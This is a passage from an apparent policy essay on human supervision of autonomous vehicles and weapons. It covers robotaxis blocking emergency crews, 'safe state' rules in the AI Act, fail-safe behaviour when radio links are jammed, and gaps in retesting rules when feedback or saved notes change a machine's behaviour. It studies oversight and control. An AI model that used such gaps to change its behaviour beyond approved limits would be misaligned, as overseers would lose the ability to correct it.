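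There is a case for leaving the numbers out, because a slow warehouse robot and a drone need different warning times, and a fixed ratio would treat a watchful supervisor with good software the same as a tired one with poor software. Testing the whole arrangement, including the staff, is probably better than setting a fixed ratio. A company could simulate a power cut across a district, or a radio failure in half of a robot team, and measure how long the last vehicle waits for help. A test of one vehicle with one attentive person would not have revealed the queue in San Francisco.

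Article 14 refers to a "safe state", but a state that is safe for one machine may be unsafe for the street around it, as when robotaxis blocked fire engines. A supervisor who has only a stop command can't move a machine that is in the way.

Connection is the other weak point, because an operator cannot halt an attack once an enemy jams the radio. The weapon then has to follow a rule chosen earlier, such as ending the attack whenever it loses contact. That rule may protect people better than a stop button, but it means humans must make the important judgement before the mission.

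Regulators have begun to respond to the robotaxi failures. After the power cut, California's motor vehicle department said it was drafting rules on the responsiveness of remote drivers. Those rules might not cover Waymo's agents, since the company insists that they don't drive. In July 2026, a federal lawmaker proposed standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

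### When feedback changes an approved machine

The rules also limit what a supervisor's feedback may change. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system can keep learning after it goes on sale if the maker planned the resulting changes and documented them in the original safety assessment. A larger change may require a new assessment. Under the machinery regulation, a machine that changes its own behaviour must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

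A reward weight that a supervisor can move only within tested limits, as in a restricted version of QuickLAP, would be fairly easy to describe in advance. It would be much harder to document every way retraining on thousands of spoken remarks might alter a policy.

Directive 3000.09 is stricter about weapons. If machine learning changes how a system operates, the military must test it again to check that it still has its safety features and works as intended. An operator could tell the vehicles "Don't approach from the east again" and they could obey for the rest of the mission, but retraining their policy on that remark would require new tests before the next mission. The directive gives less guidance on a remark that the software saves as a note and reads before every later mission, which could change the vehicles' behaviour just as much without altering the trained network.
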